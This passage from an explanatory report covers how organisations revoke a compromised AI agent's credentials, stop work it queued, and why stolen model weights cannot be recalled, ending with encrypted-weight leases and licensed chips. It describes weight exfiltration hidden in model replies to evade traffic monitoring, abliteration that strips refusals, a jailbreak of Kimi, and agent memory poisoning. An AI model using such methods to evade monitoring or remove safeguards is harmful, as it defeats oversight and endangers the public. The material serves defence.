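| Access and refresh tokens; Marrable revokes only the access token | Until Marrable revokes the refresh token and the news arrives | Up to 60 minutes after Marrable revokes the refresh token |

Shorter-lived tokens help most where a service never checks back with the issuer. A five-minute access token cuts the 60 minutes in the table to 5 and the 85 to 30. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials for agents.

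Short-lived access tokens help much less if the thief has the refresh token and nobody notices. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey by Delinea, which sells identity-security products. Companies often took a day or longer to detect their latest case of an agent reaching data outside its task, and 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. If Marrable took a day to notice, the thief could use the purchasing system for a day and 15 minutes, even with five-minute access tokens. Some companies in the survey could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the agent's open session, so "time to revoke" may need to cover both steps.

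Some services issue tokens that work only with a secret key held by the agent, so a copied token is useless unless the thief copies the key too. The Hacker News (2026) reported a February 2026 case in which malware took both from a user of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that runs on its owner's computer.

### Twelve days of access

In August 2025, a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 stole OAuth and refresh tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, according to *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025). Many companies had connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce, and the group used the tokens to copy those records from August 8 until at least August 18. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

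Salesloft, the company that sells Drift, confirmed the breach on August 19 and revoked all of Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025). The revocation came 12 days after the first known misuse of those connections, and almost all of that time went to detecting the breach.

Revoking Drift's tokens ended the thieves' access to Salesforce, but the thieves had been searching the records for other credentials, including cloud access keys and passwords, that worked independently of Drift. The security company Wiz therefore advised customers to replace every credential for every application connected to Drift. For Marrable, that would mean searching the agent's mailbox for passwords that clients had sent, since the thief could have read them.

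### How much a thief can do in the window

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) measures the damage a stolen credential allows as the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. With a credential that lasts an hour, a person who places an order every five minutes can place 12, while a program that sends a request every two seconds can send 1,800.

The paper proposes a credential that expires after a fixed number of uses. If the limit is 20, a thief can make at most 20 more requests after the owner revokes the permission, however fast the program runs. To continue, the thief needs a new credential, which the issuer will refuse to provide. Until the owner notices the theft, though, the issuer will keep renewing the credential, so the limit does not help against thefts like the Drift one.

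Even a short delay may be too long for some actions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that harm can happen in seconds and suggests that permissions whose misuse can't be undone might require approval for each use. Marrable could let the agent order bolts freely but require a person to approve any payment above $500, though a thief with the agent's login could still waste money on bolts.

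### When the news doesn't arrive

The 10 minutes for spreading the news was based on every service receiving it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice and gets an acknowledgement of its arrival, and the receiving system stores the notice. Every *gateway*, a server that checks an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool, must then enforce the revocation. The last stage is reached when nobody can find a forbidden action that took effect.

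The researchers tested what happens when the process breaks after the fourth stage. Two receiving systems each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways, revoked an agent's permission, and sent 225 requests, each of which would write a file or a database entry. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but all 112 requests assigned to the four cut-off gateways still took effect.

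The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of servers. Once the connection was repaired, the gateways refused every request. The way the requests were divided fixed the figure of 112 in advance, so the experiment does not measure how often such faults occur. It does show that an issuer can receive every acknowledgement it expects while half its gateways still let a thief in.

Liu and colleagues also tested the fault on a working agent that chose its own next step. With the connection intact, the gateways denied all 31 requests the agent made after the revocation. With the connection cut, the agent made 344 more requests, and 145 of them changed something.

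A careful owner would test the revocation on the systems that accepted the agent's token. Marrable can send a harmless request with the revoked token to the mail, calendar and purchasing systems, and consider the revocation complete only when all three refuse it. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) gives similar advice for retired agents, because an agent can disappear from a company's inventory months before its credentials stop working.

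### Permissions passed to sub-agents

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* gives the example of a travel agent, Atlas, that delegates flights to an agent called Skyway and hotels to another called Haven. If each agent has its own token, revoking Atlas's token may not stop Skyway from holding seats. The path from a person to an agent to its sub-agents is a *delegation chain*, and an owner who revokes authority at the top needs the revocation to reach every agent below.

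In one method, each token refers to the token it came from. When Skyway asks an airline to hold a seat, the airline's system checks Skyway's token, then Atlas's, and refuses if either has been withdrawn. The check takes longer with each additional token, and the airline must look up the current status of every one.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes *heartbeat* credentials, under which a sub-agent's permission lapses unless its parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. If the proof is due every five minutes, the sub-agent can keep its permission for about five minutes after the parent stops. The method relies on accurate timing and on the parent's key remaining secret. A thief with the key could keep sending the proof, and a network fault could stop an honest sub-agent halfway through a booking.

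The harm also depends on how much authority each agent passes on to its sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues argue that permission should narrow at every step, so that a sub-agent asked to summarise documents cannot change them. If Marrable's agent used a sub-agent to book crews, the sub-agent would need access only to the calendar, and anyone who stole its login could disrupt the bridge crews' bookings but could not buy steel. South warns that agents often create sub-agents with no clear way to limit the authority they pass on.

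### Work that continues after the stop

Sajjad Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that stop commands in six widely used agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, did not reliably prevent actions from taking effect afterward. Even when a company's own software works correctly, an action can still take effect if the agent has already handed the work to another system.

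*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that fits Marrable well. On Tuesday afternoon, the agent reserves $9,000 of steel brackets with a supplier, then queues a message asking a purchasing program to confirm the reservation. The accounts department uses the same program for its own orders, under a separate permission.

Marrable discovers the theft and cancels the agent's task, and the task system confirms the cancellation. Marrable revokes the agent's token, which the issuer confirms, and the agent's process ends. All three reports are accurate, but the message is still in the queue. The purchasing program reads it a minute later and confirms the reservation with its own login, and the brackets ship.

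Cancelling a task is only a request, and MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, provide only for an attempt to carry it out. Revoking a token disables only that token, which the purchasing program wasn't using. Ending the process stops the agent from creating more work on that computer but doesn't recall work it has already sent.

Marrable could stop the order by shutting down the purchasing program, but the accounts department would lose its orders too. Zhu and Wang wanted a method that would stop everything that depended on the agent's permission and nothing else.

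#### The cut and the fences

The method starts with a *cut*, a single permanent entry in a central record that ends the agent's permission. After that, nobody can issue, renew or pass on authority under that permission. The entry also fixes the list of services the agent could have reached and the messages still in transit between them.

The cut does not block work already under way, so each service on the list then sets up a *fence*, a rule that rejects any action depending on the retired permission. The service applies the rule just before an action becomes final. If the purchasing program had set up its fence before reading the agent's message, it would not confirm the brackets. Because the services set up their fences one at a time, an action can still become final after the cut but before the fence is in place. The service must then produce a signed receipt for that action, so that Marrable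 has a list of what to undo.

Messages need to be tracked separately because one can still be in transit when the sending system correctly reports that it has nothing left to send and the receiving system correctly reports that nothing has come in. Zhu and Wang give each message a unique number and require proof that the receiving service accepted it, rejected it at a fence or let it expire.

Shared work may continue if it has another sufficient permission. The purchasing program can keep serving the accounts department, whose permission never depended on the agent, but an order that needed both permissions has to stop. Under this method, nobody can turn the agent's order into an accounts order just by relabelling it. The system must approve the same order again under the accounts department's current permission.

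#### The three verdicts

After the services report, a checker gives one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means that nothing more can take effect under the retired permission. *Not quiescent* means the checker has found something still live, such as an unread message. *Indeterminate* means evidence is missing, perhaps because a service has not replied.

Waiting never turns an indeterminate verdict into a quiescent one. If Marrable's steel supplier cannot block an order or report its status, the verdict could stay indeterminate permanently, so someone should telephone the supplier. Zhu and Wang prove that no checker could settle such a case, because a supplier with a live order would look the same from outside as one without.

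#### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran 17 test cases. In the main comparison, they tried to stop the same already scheduled action in different ways. In both cases with cancellation alone, the system acknowledged the cancellation but the action still took effect. The action also took effect in the one case with a cut and no fence. In both cases with a cut and a fence, the service rejected the action. Two more cases showed that the fence survived a restart and held against a program that still had an out-of-date record.

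All 17 cases matched the outcomes Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

The tests ran on a local machine against simulated services, and the "actions" were entries in a file. They show that the fence caused the rejection, since the cases differed only in the fence, but not that a bank, a mail provider or a steel supplier would install one. The formal proof assumes that the list of services is complete, that every service reports honestly, and that every action passes through a point where a fence can stop it. If an agent could reach a supplier missing from the list, a quiescent verdict would not cover orders placed there.

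A quiescent verdict also does not undo completed actions. If the brackets shipped before the fence was in place, Marrable still has the receipt and the brackets.

### Getting the agent back

Marrable should give its agent a new identity when the old one has been stolen. The old identity can stay suspended so that its records survive, and any later attempt to use it will stand out in the logs. The replacement needs new tokens for every service. Help Net Security describes a common complication in which the agent shares a token with other automated programs. Nobody can tell which permissions belong to which program, and revoking the token stops all the programs that use it. Separate credentials for each agent avoid this and take little effort to set up at the start.

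The thief may have read the agent's memory. The malware that hit the OpenClaw user also took the agent's instruction file and memory files. Hudson Rock, the security company that found the infection, said the memory probably contained daily logs of the owner's activities, private messages and upcoming appointments. Marrable's agent may have clients' names, prices and gate codes in its memory, and the company would have to warn the affected clients.

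The second is for anything the thief may have written in the agent's memory, such as a note that a certain client always pays to a new bank account, which the new agent would inherit. Surapani and colleagues list this *memory poisoning* as a reason to revoke an agent's authority. Before connecting the new agent, Marrable should restore the memory from a copy made before the theft or, if it has none, read every entry made since the theft.

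Sorting the thief's actions from the agent's is harder, since both used the same login. Comparing the purchasing system's log with the agent's can help. If an order appears only in the purchasing system's log, the thief probably placed it directly. An order in both logs could still be fraudulent, because the thief may have used a forged e-mail to trick the agent into placing it.

The staff can then work through the list in order of how easily each action can be undone. They can delete a draft, cancel a crew booking by telephone, and perhaps return the brackets for a fee. A payment may take days to recover, if the bank can recover it at all. Nobody can unsend an e-mail, so the best remedy is to send a correction. Each correction is a new action that needs its own permission. The old agent no longer has any, so a person or the new agent must make the corrections.

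A company that wants to explain an agent's actions later has to save the right records while the agent is running. Help Net Security gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose agent refused a loan and a lawyer who asks why two years later. To answer, the lender needs to know which model and instructions the agent was using that day, what data it saw, which tools it called and what policy was in force. A copy of the agent's final settings might not show this, because they could have changed considerably since the refusal.

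### Agents whose owner has left or is unknown

Marrable forgot to close a contractor's account in the spring. If the contractor had also built an agent to file the day's photographs every night, the agent would still be running, and no one at the company would know who was responsible for it.

If the sponsor of a registered agent leaves the company, Microsoft's Entra identity service automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. SC Media's *Who owns the agent?* quotes Manish Acharya of Saviynt as saying that companies in a hurry typically don't name an owner at all. Saviynt sells a service similar to Entra, but the problem he describes is an ordinary one. Having a manager inherit an agent is only slightly better than having no owner if the manager doesn't know what the agent does.

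SC Media's *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* suggests asking, whenever someone leaves, whether that person created any agents, whether they are still running and whether they should be. The person who left would be best able to answer, but may no longer be reachable.

An unregistered agent, which Surapani and colleagues call a *shadow agent*, is harder to find because it appears in no directory. It often uses a shared key or an employee's login, so the services it contacts cannot identify its owner. To find such agents, Marrable would have to list every credential that its mail, calendar, purchasing and storage systems still accept, and ask who uses each one. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome rules encourage people to build agents in secret, and they recommend making registration the easier route. Microsoft similarly warns that blocking agent identities may lead staff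 to build agents under ordinary application accounts, where they are harder to spot.

If an unknown agent is sending data to a stranger, Marrable should revoke its credentials immediately. If the agent seems harmless, the company has time to find out what depends on it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends studying the last 60 days of an agent's activity, then deactivating it without fully removing it.

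Even 60 days of logs may not include a rare task. If in January Marrable deleted an agent that prepared a quarterly safety return, the staff might not notice until April, two months after Microsoft's 30-day restoration period had ended. If Marrable had suspended the agent instead, the staff could switch it back on.

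## Why a copied model cannot be recalled

Marrable can suspend its agent because the mail, calendar and purchasing systems check a login before they act. The intruder who copied the crack-finding weights needs none of those systems, so the copy will keep working whatever Marrable does to its own accounts. Nobody can recall such a copy. A stop command works only if software at the other end receives it and carries it out, but a weights file is only data, and whoever holds it chooses the software that runs it. Deleting some of the copies would not be enough either, because anyone with a remaining copy can make more.

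### Nothing to receive the command

The inspector could lock the stolen iPhone because the phone's software receives the command and carries it out. A weights file does nothing until another program reads it, and it contains no address to report to.

As a partial exception, some older model file formats can carry code that a computer runs when it opens the file, and an owner could in principle hide code there that contacts them. This would fail if the thief opened the file on a machine with no internet connection or converted it to a format that holds only numbers. Many developers already prefer number-only formats because criminals hide malware in the older ones.

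For the same reason, a model's maker can't repair copies that other people hold. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, took a week of conversation to get Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 past its safeguards, after which the model produced bomb-making instructions. CBS News reported that Mindgard had told Moonshot and had not heard back. Even if Moonshot had fixed the model quickly, the fix would have reached only the people who chose to download the new version, whereas a phone maker can send a security update to every phone it still supports.

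### The holder chooses the software

To get past Activation Lock, a thief has to defeat software that Apple wrote, running on a chip that Apple designed to reject altered versions. But most programs that run model weights are free, and anyone can read and change them. Even if Marrable had written its own program that required authorization from the company's server before loading the crack-finding model, the intruder would have loaded the weights with a different program.

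The holder can also change the weights. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is learned in training and stored in the weights, so editing them can remove it. Developers call this *abliteration*. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

If Marrable had encrypted the weights so that only approved chips could unlock them, it would still control a step the thief needs to run the model.

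### One surviving copy is enough

Anyone with one remaining copy of a model can replace all the copies that were deleted. Recovering stolen phones is different, because each phone the police return helps its owner even if others stay missing.

Suppose twenty people hold the crack-finding weights, and Marrable has a 90% chance of finding each one and getting their copy deleted. If the chances are independent, the probability that all twenty copies are deleted is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. With fifty holders, it is about 0.5%. These figures are invented, and they are generous because Marrable would not know how many holders there were.

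Copying is also fast. A one-terabyte model is eight trillion bits, so sending it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or two hours and 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Real transfers are somewhat slower. If everyone with a copy sent it to one new person every 13 minutes, there would be more than a thousand copies after two hours and 13 minutes.

### Smuggling weights out of a data centre

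Connection speed matters less if the owner monitors outgoing traffic. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has broken into a server that runs a hosted model and can read its unencrypted weights, but has to send them out over the network. The provider allows only as much outgoing traffic as its customers need, and inspects it. The attacker therefore opens many fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary replies to them.

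The number of days this takes is

days = (size of the model ÷ compression) ÷ (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of it that can hide stolen data).

The researchers assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 terabytes) and at most 200,000 fake accounts, with stolen data hidden in a tenth of the traffic. They also assumed a 0.1% chance of detection per day. The table shows the results of their formula with those values.

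| What each account receives in a day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | Under 4 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | About 4½ hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | 7 minutes |

With text alone, the attacker has a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected with the full weights and an 83% chance with the compressed ones. The second row shows the paper's main finding, that compression cuts the time the theft takes from months to days. In that row, if the provider has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the attacker would probably escape notice at either size, with an 89% chance even for the full weights. If the provider were ten times as likely to notice each day, the attacker's chance would be 31% with the full weights and 96% with the compressed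 ones.

Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs well immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later. Brown and colleagues split the weights into short groups, replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared list, and briefly trained the rebuilt model to restore its performance.

One experiment compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from the usual 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it using about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, against 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights, given the same repair, scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the ability must have survived in the compressed weights.

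A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, possibly because it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper also reports that compression of up to 100 times may be possible, but that figure depends mainly on Llama-3-70B, which was tested for how closely the rebuilt numbers matched the originals and not given the full tests of its abilities. The 32-fold figure in the table is slightly beyond the strongest compression tested on Qwen2-1.5B, which lowered that model's score by eight points. The general finding is convincing, but nobody has shown that a thief could shrink a frontier model this far and still repair it.

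Brown and colleagues tested three defences. The first trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. An attacker can undo much of this with a standard calculation. The researchers recovered one layer of a model that way, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder. They preferred the third defence, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the owner stored that copy. The mark takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. It helps an owner trace a stolen copy but does not stop anyone from using it.

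They also support strict limits on a server's uploads, which their calculation already assumes. Marrable had no such limit, so its intruder didn't need compression or fake accounts.

### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023. In February, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a *torrent*, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also supply it to others. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but a torrent has no single host that can remove it. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published a free program that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, so people with the weights did not need Meta's software either. By July, Meta was letting anyone download the next version,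 Llama 2.

Few victims of more recent thefts have confirmed them by name. Google's account does not name the companies whose models extortion gangs stole in 2026. The clearest named case is Fireworks, which had two breaches that October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Both Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, and the Russian business magazine Инк list model weights among the affected data. Fireworks' customers often train open-weight models further on private data, as Marrable did. An incomplete model may be of little use to a thief, or it may be nearly as good as the finished one.

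Инк reports that Fireworks noticed the second intrusion the day it happened, but the intruders had still reached customers' data. This is unsurprising given how quickly files can be copied.

The breach exposed an access key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks. An attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, found other credentials in them, and used those to get into more of Cursor's systems. On October 29 the attacker put a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Cursor deactivated the key and replaced the credentials. It could not retrieve the session records, but the credentials in them, which were the most dangerous part, no longer worked because Cursor's systems stopped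 accepting them. A developer cannot disable copied model weights this way, because they work without any service accepting them.

Other well-known thefts and leaks from AI companies did not involve weights. In early 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents. Ding had uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. Google found the uploads only after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as a company's chief executive, according to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a judge threw out part of the conviction in August. In March 2026 Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool Claude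 Code because of a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

In April, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, which they found partly by guessing its location from information leaked earlier (Fortune, 2026). They appear to have used it only on Anthropic's servers.

### Copying the abilities without the file

*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. Someone sends a hosted model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones, without ever obtaining the first model's weights. The OECD records that Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to distill Claude, against Anthropic's terms of service.

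The provider can close the accounts to stop further answers from being collected, but it can't withdraw the answers already given or control the model trained on them. A mark hidden in the original weights would not be in the new model's weights. Brown and colleagues note that in earlier research distilled models usually performed significantly worse than the originals, whereas a thief with the weights has the whole model. But distillation needs only a customer account, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose part of what makes the model valuable.

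### What still limits a thief

A thief who holds a very large model has to find computers that can run it. The 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' calculation would need 45 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Compressing it to a quarter of its size, which is common practice, reduces that to 12. The extreme compression they studied doesn't help here, because the thief has to expand the weights again to repair them.

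Few criminals own a dozen such chips, but many could rent them. A cloud company can close a customer's account if it learns what the customer is running. Gangs that already break into other companies' cloud accounts could use those instead of renting. The difficulty of getting a dozen chips doesn't protect Marrable, because its 40-gigabyte model fits on one.

Stolen copies also become outdated. Lin Qiao, the chief executive of Fireworks, told the Observer in *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026) that some customers retrain their models weekly, daily or even every few hours, as their applications change and better base models appear. Qiao sells this retraining, so the examples may be unusual. A thief who copied one of those models would soon fall behind its owner, and could catch up only with fresh private data. Qiao said, "Data is the moat, because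 it cannot be copied," but three months later intruders reached customers' datasets at Fireworks.

A stolen model becomes outdated over time, which protects its owner's competitive position more than it protects the public. A model that can find flaws in software will still find them after its owner has released a better one, though defenders may by then have fixed the flaws that are easiest to find. Marrable's stolen model, however, might be useful to a rival for a long time, because cracks in concrete look the same from one year to the next.

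A holder who sells access to a copied model is easier to reach than one who keeps it on a private machine, because the seller needs a host, a way to take payments and customers, and the owner can complain to each company involved. Respectable holders may also follow the owner's terms without being forced to. When Stanford researchers built Alpaca on Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, they barred commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence did. Getting known copies deleted is therefore worth doing, since it can keep a stolen model out of shops and large companies even if a few people go on running it.

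### What SB 1047 asked developers to shut down

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, addressed this problem in its definitions. It would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which reproduces the text, marks it as defunct.

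A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping the covered models and modified versions that the developer controlled. The duty did not cover a copy on a thief's computer or one that someone else had lawfully downloaded.

Critics could fairly object that limiting the duty to copies a developer controls left out the most dangerous ones. But developers could have complied with a duty to switch off copies in other people's hands only by never releasing weights and never losing them. Developers of open-weight models had feared such a duty, and the limit addressed part of their objection.

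The bill would have addressed theft in other ways, by requiring developers to protect their weights against unauthorized access from before training began and to report thefts to the state's attorney general. Developers could also have been sued over severe harm that their storage of the model had materially enabled, so a company that guarded its weights carelessly might have been held liable for what a thief did with them.

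## Hardware that must keep renewing permission to run a model

Marrable cannot recall the crack-finding weights that the intruder copied, but it could have arranged in advance for any copy to work only while the company kept approving it. A *lease* is permission to run something that expires unless someone renews it. A hotel key card works this way. The lock stops accepting the card at noon on the last day, so the front desk doesn't have to chase a guest who takes it home.

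London's phone thieves wrap phones in foil to block lock commands, but if a phone needed a regularly renewed lease to keep working, the foil would block the renewal too. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues that chips should be licensed because nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no internet connection.

Permission to run a model can be made temporary in two ways. The owner can encrypt the weights and issue a key that expires, or the chip can be built to stop working without a valid licence. Cloud companies already sell the components needed to issue temporary keys, but the licensed chip exists only as a design.

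### Lending out the key

Suppose Marrable retrains its model, and a county roads department wants to run it on the county's own server because the department's rules require photographs of bridges to stay in the building. Marrable wants the income but does not want to hand over the weights.

It encrypts them and gives the county the encrypted file. The decryption key stays on a *key service*, a server that stores keys and controls who can get them. Without the key, the 40-gigabyte file is useless to the county and to anyone who steals it.

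An intruder could still take the weights while the county's server has them decrypted. A *secure enclave*, a part of a chip that keeps data encrypted and hidden even from the machine's operator, is meant to prevent this. The county's administrator can start the enclave, shut it down and send it photographs, but cannot read its memory. Engineers call running programs this way *confidential computing*.

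Marrable also needs to know that the key is going to a real enclave running the right program. It relies on *attestation*, which is signed proof from a chip of what it is and what software it is running. The exchange goes like this:

1. The enclave starts, and the chip computes a fingerprint of the program inside it. Changing one character of the program changes the fingerprint.
2. Marrable's key service sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before.
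3. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the random number, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops the county from sending an old statement again.
4. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's records, looks for the fingerprint on Marrable's list of approved programs, and confirms that the county still has permission.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key, itself encrypted so that only this enclave can open it.
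6. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts looking for cracks.

The lease is a rule in the approved program that makes it erase the key and the decrypted weights after a set time, such as 24 hours, and then repeat the exchange. To revoke the county's permission, Marrable sets its own key service to refuse the next request, so no command has to reach the county's building.

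If the county removed the timer from the program, the fingerprint would change and the key service would reject the altered version. An operator usually controls the machine's clock, so the county could also try setting it back. The program therefore has to take the time from a source that Marrable trusts. Marrable must approve each new version of its program before the county installs it, or the update will lock out a paying customer.

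The same arrangement also works when hardware is stolen. A thief who takes the county's server has only the encrypted file once the power is off. If the thief turns the server back on, the key service won't send it the decryption key, much as Apple's activation server won't activate a stolen iPhone.

### Speed and use today

Turning on the protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 10% in published benchmarks of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022. The arithmetic inside the chip runs at nearly full speed. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way between the server's main processor and the AI chip, so a long answer from a large model is barely slowed, while a small model handling many short requests slows down more. Nvidia advertises its later Blackwell chips as nearly as fast with the protection as without it. Marrable's model takes in large photographs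 and gives short answers, so the company should time its own program before promising the county anything.

Large companies already run models in enclaves. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models inside enclaves on Google's own chips. Google built it mainly to keep users' data private, not to cut off a copy of Gemini. Microsoft and Google also rent out machines with enclaves and offer key services that release a key only after checking an attestation. NVIDIA runs a remote service that checks attestations from its chips, and uses it in a monitoring product for data centres. Marrable could therefore assemble the county's system from products and services already on the market.

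Few AI companies seem to have gone that far with their most valuable weights. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field most needed to do. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof "secure weight module", a dedicated hardware device that has yet to be designed, ranked eighth. Their high ranking on a list of work to be done suggests that these protections are not yet routine. Several of the lead researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, though neither item is a service of that kind.

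### A chip with an allowance

Petrie proposes building the lease into the chip. An AI chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called *security blocks*, spread among the parts that do the calculating. Each block keeps a count called its *usage allowance*, which is zero when the chip powers on. The allowance rises by a set amount when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

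To get a licence, the block generates a *nonce*, a random number meant for a single use, and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an *authorizer*. The authorizer might be a national regulator or a group of countries that have signed an agreement. It signs a licence for that nonce with a private key. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up.

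A public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so somebody who took a chip apart would find no secret to copy. Old licences cannot be reused, because each is valid for only one nonce. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

If each licence adds a million operations, a block that has used 600,000 of them has 400,000 left. Another licence raises that to 1.4 million, and if the authorizer then refuses all further licences, the block performs those operations and stops. None of the four rules caps the allowance, so an authorizer would have to avoid issuing licences too far ahead of need. A holder might also have a licence it has not yet given to the chip, which would add another million.

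The allowance measures work rather than time, so a chip left idle for a month can pick up where it stopped. But a chip that loses power starts again with no allowance. If the power fails while the licence server is also down, even an honest owner's chip will not run until the server returns.

#### Why thousands of blocks

Petrie's design uses many blocks so that an attacker can't defeat it by getting past a single check. Each block is responsible for something the chip can't do without, such as part of the addition circuitry or a switch that sends data left or right, so disconnecting the blocks would break the chip. In most computer security an attacker needs to succeed only once, but here they would have to get round most of the blocks, one by one, without damaging the ordinary circuits next to them.

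Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Petrie wants the design to stop a well-funded group, such as a secret project with a billion dollars, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a government that has the chips and doesn't mind being noticed. Such a government might know of an unpublished weakness in the signature method or have people inside the factory. Petrie proposes inspecting a sample of finished chips under a microscope and putting several different kinds of block on each chip, so that one discovery would not defeat them all.

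One of those kinds uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret random bits, and each licence must supply the 50 bits that the block asks for. At roughly one licence a month, Petrie allows for about 100 over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of any 50 bits requested and would have to guess the rest from 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block takes a second to check each answer, trying them all would take about a year.

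#### What exists and what doesn't

Petrie has published a design and estimates of its size, but no working chip. Building one would require cooperation from the leading chip designers. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing what is already in data centres takes longer. Petrie's earlier proposal would put a similar off-switch in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and use security features the chips already have. That would be much quicker, but a skilled physical attack on one weak point might defeat it.

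Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include a similar idea, offline licensing, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, their plan for a "Pause Button" that would let governments halt the training of dangerous AI systems. The plan also lists chips with a built-in ceiling on computation and chips that connect only in fixed groups. The researchers write that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that change the hardware, are not ready to deploy, although they have good reason to present the technology as close, since several of them are independent and one is from the campaign group PauseAI.

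Operators would have objections too. The chips would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces at a time, and operators who deliberately keep a data centre off the internet might worry that other data could leave with the nonces. A flaw in the blocks could also stop lawful work.

Licensing chips would do little about Marrable's stolen model, because the licence would authorize the chip and not the model running on it. The thief could run the weights on a rented, licensed chip or on an older one that needs no licence. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular weights or approved tasks. A list of banned models would be as easy to evade as a register of stolen ones, so the chip would have to run only models on an approved list. Everyone who trained a model, including Marrable, would then need somebody's approval to use it.

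### An hour or thirty days

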